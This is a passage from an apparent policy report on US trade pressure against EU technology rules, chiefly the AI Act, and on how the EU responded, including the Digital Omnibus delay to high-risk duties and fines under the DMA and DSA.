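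Without a notice, the case has no legal scope, and Trump's post is the only indication of what it would cover. He complained about fines on Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon. European authorities had imposed such fines under the DMA, ordinary competition law and the GDPR. Nothing in the reported text of the post concerns the AI Act. The USTR could still write a broader notice. ITIF had argued in March that the 2019 cases on digital taxes were too narrow and that the administration needed a comprehensive investigation.

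Penfrat (2026), a digital rights advocate in Brussels, quoted an October POLITICO report that Washington had again warned that it would not lower tariffs on EU steel and various other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. POLITICO cited two people with knowledge of a meeting at which the Commission had passed the message on to member states. The steel tariffs stood at 50 percent on 1 December, when Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) covered the strain they were putting on the trade deal.

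### Two other Section 301 cases

In 2026 the administration took two other Section 301 cases against the EU much further than the one Trump announced, though they are easy to confuse with it. In the first, the USTR announced tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on dozens of economies, which it accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. It announced them on 23 July, the day before Trump's post.

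The second concerned manufacturing. In late November, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had "structural excess capacity", meaning factories that can produce far more than the market needs, and that their practices were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. It proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods and up to 20 percent on Chinese ones, with comments due on 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) reported that the tariffs would apply to only some goods and that the 14 economies include Japan, India, Switzerland and Bangladesh. The proposed EU rate matches the ceiling in the 2025 deal, which suggests that the administration wants to rebuild the tariffs it lost in court. Because the finding is about excess factory capacity, weakening the AI Act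 or the DMA would not address it.

### How central is the AI Act?

The AI Act has been a secondary target of US pressure. The USTR listed it twice, American diplomats lobbied against its code of practice, and a House subcommittee held a hearing on it in May 2025. But when Trump or his officials threatened tariffs over particular European technology rules, they cited digital taxes, platform laws or fines.

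Timing is part of the explanation. Trump's angriest threats came within a day of a fine on Google, and the AI Act had produced no comparable event. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, nine days after his post, and the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. A billion-dollar fine on an American company is also much easier to explain as a grievance than a duty to document training data.

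Counting public mentions may understate the Act's importance. The objections to the code of practice became public only through press reports, and officials may have raised the Act in other private talks. Ifri (2026), a French think tank, describes a systematic campaign against technology regulation on both sides of the Atlantic, which the administration justifies with warnings about stifled innovation, competition with China and "censorship". The first two arguments apply to the AI Act at least as well as they apply to the DMA. A large fine on an American AI developer could therefore quickly make the Act a higher priority for the administration. So far, though, the administration has tied lower steel tariffs to softer enforcement of the DMA and has made no known offer of that kind on the AI Act.

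## How did the EU respond, and did the pressure change the AI Act?

The Commission does not seem to have replied to the March 2025 report. EU officials focused instead on Trump's tariffs, dismissing the formula behind them as "neither credible nor justified", according to Euronews (2025). The EU later responded to the wider US pressure, but mentioned the AI Act in only a few of its statements.

### The official line in 2025

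In early April 2025, Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, accused the EU of "lawfare" against American technology companies. The Commission replied that it would keep its digital rules out of the trade talks. Later that month, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, welcomed a temporary pause in US tariffs but ruled out dismantling the rules to get a deal, according to Digital Watch's *EU refuses to soften tech laws for Trump trade deal*.

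At the start of July, she told Politico that the AI Act, the DMA and the DSA were "not part of trade negotiations from our side", according to the Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*. Most other statements concern only the platform laws. In the European Commission's *Response to concern over US influence on DMA enforcement* (2025), for example, two directors assured Penfrat that the trade talks had "no bearing" on their work to make gatekeepers comply.

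The Joint Statement made this line harder to defend because the EU promised in it to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". At the European Commission's *EC Midday press briefing of 26/08/2025* (2025), spokespeople insisted that the deal did not cover technology laws and that regulating was the EU's "sovereign right". When a reporter asked what the phrase about barriers did cover, they declined to say. The deal did affect the Commission's planned telecoms law. The EU had promised not to adopt network usage fees, and two days after the briefing Table.Media's *Digital Networks Act* (2025) reported that the proposal would come late and without the fees.

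At the same briefing, the Commission denied targeting American companies and pointed out that its last three DSA decisions concerned AliExpress, Temu and TikTok. Its recent DMA decisions, however, concerned Apple and Meta.

Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, went further than her colleagues and said the EU should be ready to abandon the trade deal if Washington tried to force it to change its digital rules, according to PYMNTS's *Ribera Urges EU to Stand Firm Against US Demands on Digital Policy* (2025). In December, after Lutnick tied steel tariffs to digital rules, the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the rules as "democratically adopted" and promised to "protect our tech sovereignty", according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025).

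### Parliament, companies and governments

The European Parliament defended the AI Act specifically in a non-binding resolution of 20 May 2026, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*. Members called the Act a "benchmark" to promote abroad and warned that outside interference could dilute EU standards. They also wanted trade agreements to preserve regulators' technical access to AI systems, and wanted independent researchers to have access to source code. In 2023 and 2024, the USTR had objected to much narrower access, limited to authorities.

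The resolution passed by 527 votes to 62, with 59 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements*. The text also warns against "premature or excessive" regulation, so members who wanted a lighter AI Act could vote for it too, which makes the large majority less significant. Parliament approved the US trade deal the following month by 440 votes to 151. Stan (2026) pointed out in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that the approval left open whether the DMA and DSA would survive American pressure.

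Many European companies wanted the Act delayed. On 3 July 2025, more than 45 organizations, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked von der Leyen for a two-year pause in the duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to RANE, a risk-analysis company. In June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had also called for a pause. The Commission refused on 4 July. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) that the deadlines were in the law, so "there is no stop the clock." He added that a simplification package was coming later in the year.

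Other Europeans urged the Commission to hold firm. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), by the European think tank CFG, mentions an appeal by more than 40 experts alongside the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, and another by 52 civil society organizations.

### The digital dialogue of 2026

On 1 April 2026, the Commission announced it was in talks with Washington about setting up a dialogue on digital technologies and markets. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*, a spokesperson said the talks should "clear up misunderstandings", but that EU legislation remained "non-negotiable". Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, met the Commission that day and complained of the AI Act's "stifling effect" on AI development in Europe.

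Šefčovič described the Commission's position in an interview at the end of April, after several days in Washington: "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk" (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026, *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*). The Americans wanted direct talks on particular issues, not a formal structure like the Biden-era Trade and Technology Council. In June, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Virkkunen would be responsible for bringing Washington into a dialogue about the EU's digital cases against American companies (*EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen*, 2026).

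The Commission calls its laws non-negotiable but can still discuss them because it separates their text from their application. It cannot change the text without a vote of Parliament and the member states, but it has a lot of discretion over which cases to open, when to decide them and how large a fine to impose. Euronews (2025) reported that Lutnick's demand for balance concerned the application of the rules and that he did not ask the EU to repeal them. The Commission was therefore agreeing to discuss something close to what he wanted, even as it refused to negotiate the text.

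The dialogue was not necessarily a surrender. *The EU must keep digital policy off the table* (Meyers, 2025) had suggested a dialogue on the DMA as one of several superficial concessions that would require the EU to give up little, because the Commission would still have to enforce the law impartially. But the Americans wanted more than a dialogue. After the Google fine of July 2026, Greer said in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". The Commission could hardly agree to stop enforcing the law while claiming that its enforcement was independent of trade.

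Its public replies that summer took the same line as in 2025. When Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff over digital taxes in June, a spokesperson promised a quick and firm response to any unilateral measures, according to 惠's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *欧盟回应特朗普关税威胁* (2026). On 2 September, Virkkunen played down the regulatory gap with the United States and pointed to American courts' role in policing the industry, according to Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026). A week later, the Russian state agency Sputnik summarized a *Financial Times* interview in which Anthony Whelan, the head of the Commission's competition department, denied that geopolitical pressure was stopping the Commission from opening cases against American companies (*欧盟委员会：欧盟不顾“地缘政治压力”将继续监管美国公司在欧运营*, 2026). None of these replies dealt specifically with the AI Act.

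### What the Digital Omnibus changed

By then the EU had amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date under the Digital Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
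| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission had proposed that the duties apply by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, with a power to apply them earlier once technical standards were ready. Critics objected, as CFG noted, that companies would not know when to comply. The adopted law has fixed dates instead.

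The ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nudification apps, which make fake nude images of real people, made the Act stricter. Lawmakers added it after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualized images of real women in early 2026. American pressure evidently did not stop the EU from adding a rule prompted largely by an American product. The Act also kept its main duties for providers of general-purpose models.

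### Did American pressure cause the delay?

The timing is consistent with US pressure having caused the delay. In its letter of 25 April 2025 opposing the code of practice, the US Mission also asked the Commission to pause the entire Act until it had dealt with American concerns, according to RANE. Less than three weeks later, a senior EU official said the Commission was open to "targeted changes", and in November the Commission proposed the delay.

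The drive to simplify EU law began before Trump won the November 2024 election. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness that heavy regulation was holding back European companies, and von der Leyen built much of her second-term programme on his advice. It is harder to tell from the timing whether US pressure caused the delay to the AI Act, because the Commission changed its mind between July and November 2025, when it had requests for a pause from both Europe and the US.

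Virkkunen's statement that the Act was outside the trade talks is not strong evidence either, since the Commission would want to deny giving way. The best evidence of American involvement is a partial admission in the *Financial Times*, which reported on 7 November 2025 that the Commission was considering a pause in parts of the Act. A senior EU official told the newspaper that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. This shows only that the two sides discussed changes, not what the EU would have done otherwise.

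Lobbying records can show who had access to officials, but seldom whether a meeting changed anything. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, put the technology industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. Companies, some of them European, spent this money, not the US government. The EU's lobbying register generally doesn't cover foreign embassies, so most of what American diplomats did would not appear in it.

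The late technical standards explain more of the delay. The Act sets many high-risk duties in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these into specific requirements, and a company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. In July, a reporter at the Commission's briefing said they would not finish until the summer of 2026, which would have left companies a few weeks at most to prepare. The reporter also said that Virkkunen had called for companies to get a year after the standards were final. That year would end in the summer of 2027, a few months before the new date for most high-risk systems.

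The standards also explain why the EU delayed only some of the duties. Providers of general-purpose models could rely on the code of practice instead, so their duties began on schedule in August 2025. The US Mission had attacked these rules most directly, and they fall mainly on American companies. If the Commission had mostly wanted to please Washington, it would probably have delayed them first. It postponed the high-risk rules, which matter greatly to European manufacturers such as Siemens and Philips, which had both asked for the pause. American sellers of hiring or credit software also benefit from the delay, but no more than their European competitors.

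European governments supported the delay. France and Germany called for a 12-month postponement of the high-risk rules on 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission published its proposal. Their request came too late to have shaped the text, but it shows that the EU's two largest economies wanted a delay themselves.

The EU also had domestic reasons to simplify its rules. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) found that the Act overlaps with other EU laws. For example, a company may have to assess the same system's effects on fundamental rights under the Act and on data protection under the GDPR. They warned that these burdens may hurt European start-ups more than multinationals. But they mainly suggested joint guidance and light amendments, so their study is better support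 for simplification than for a delay of more than a year.

American influence on the code of practice is more plausible, because the Commission finished the code less than three months after the US Mission's letter. Meyers thought the final version dropped some onerous rules from earlier drafts, but he attributed many of the changes to the Commission's wish to spare European AI companies paperwork. He suggested that the EU present the changes to Washington as a win anyway. Even with these changes, Meta refused to sign the code, and CCIA still called it a disproportionate burden.

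American pressure probably made the delay easier to propose and may have made it longer. But the EU would probably have postponed the high-risk rules even without that pressure, because the standards were so late and large European companies and governments were asking for more time.

### Fines under the DMA and DSA

The DMA and DSA offer a rough check on whether US pressure changed the AI Act. The administration attacked those two laws much more often than the AI Act, so if the EU was conceding to US threats, it should have conceded on those laws first.

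There are signs that US pressure partly softened the EU's enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In March 2025, the *Financial Times* ran a headline saying the EU was set to limit fines on Apple and Meta "to avoid Trump ire", according to a news digest by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The following month, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA. Each fine was about 0.15 percent of the company's yearly revenue, while the law allows up to 10 percent. However, the Commission also had reasons unrelated to US pressure to start low, because these were the first DMA fines and the law's duties had applied for only about a year.

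A clearer case came in September 2025, though it involved ordinary competition law. Reuters reported that the Commission had delayed fining Google over its advertising business after Šefčovič raised concerns about the trade talks. The Commission announced the fine a few days later. Trade therefore seems to have affected the timing of at least one decision, despite the assurances that trade and enforcement were separate.

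But the Commission continued to issue fines. In December 2025, it fined X about $140 million, according to Briefly's *Bursting AI bubble may be EU's "secret weapon" in clash with Trump*. This was the first fine under the DSA, and X has challenged it in court. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA, more than the Apple and Meta fines combined. Corlin and Tadeo reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had also refused to reopen either law.

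The EU thus amended the law that Washington had attacked less. It may have chosen the AI Act as an easy concession, because many Europeans wanted the change anyway. If so, it got little in return. Four months after the Commission proposed the delay, the USTR listed the Act again, and Helberg criticized it the next day. The steel tariffs did not come down. Similarly, the EU narrowed its supply-chain laws under pressure from businesses. The United States said the changes did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

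The political mood in Europe also made concessions less attractive while lawmakers worked on the Omnibus. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, describes Trump's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point that hardened European officials' attitude to Washington. He also thinks the two sides' AI policies have been moving closer together. The delay to the high-risk rules fits both observations, since European lawmakers passed it when few of them wanted to be seen doing Trump a favour.
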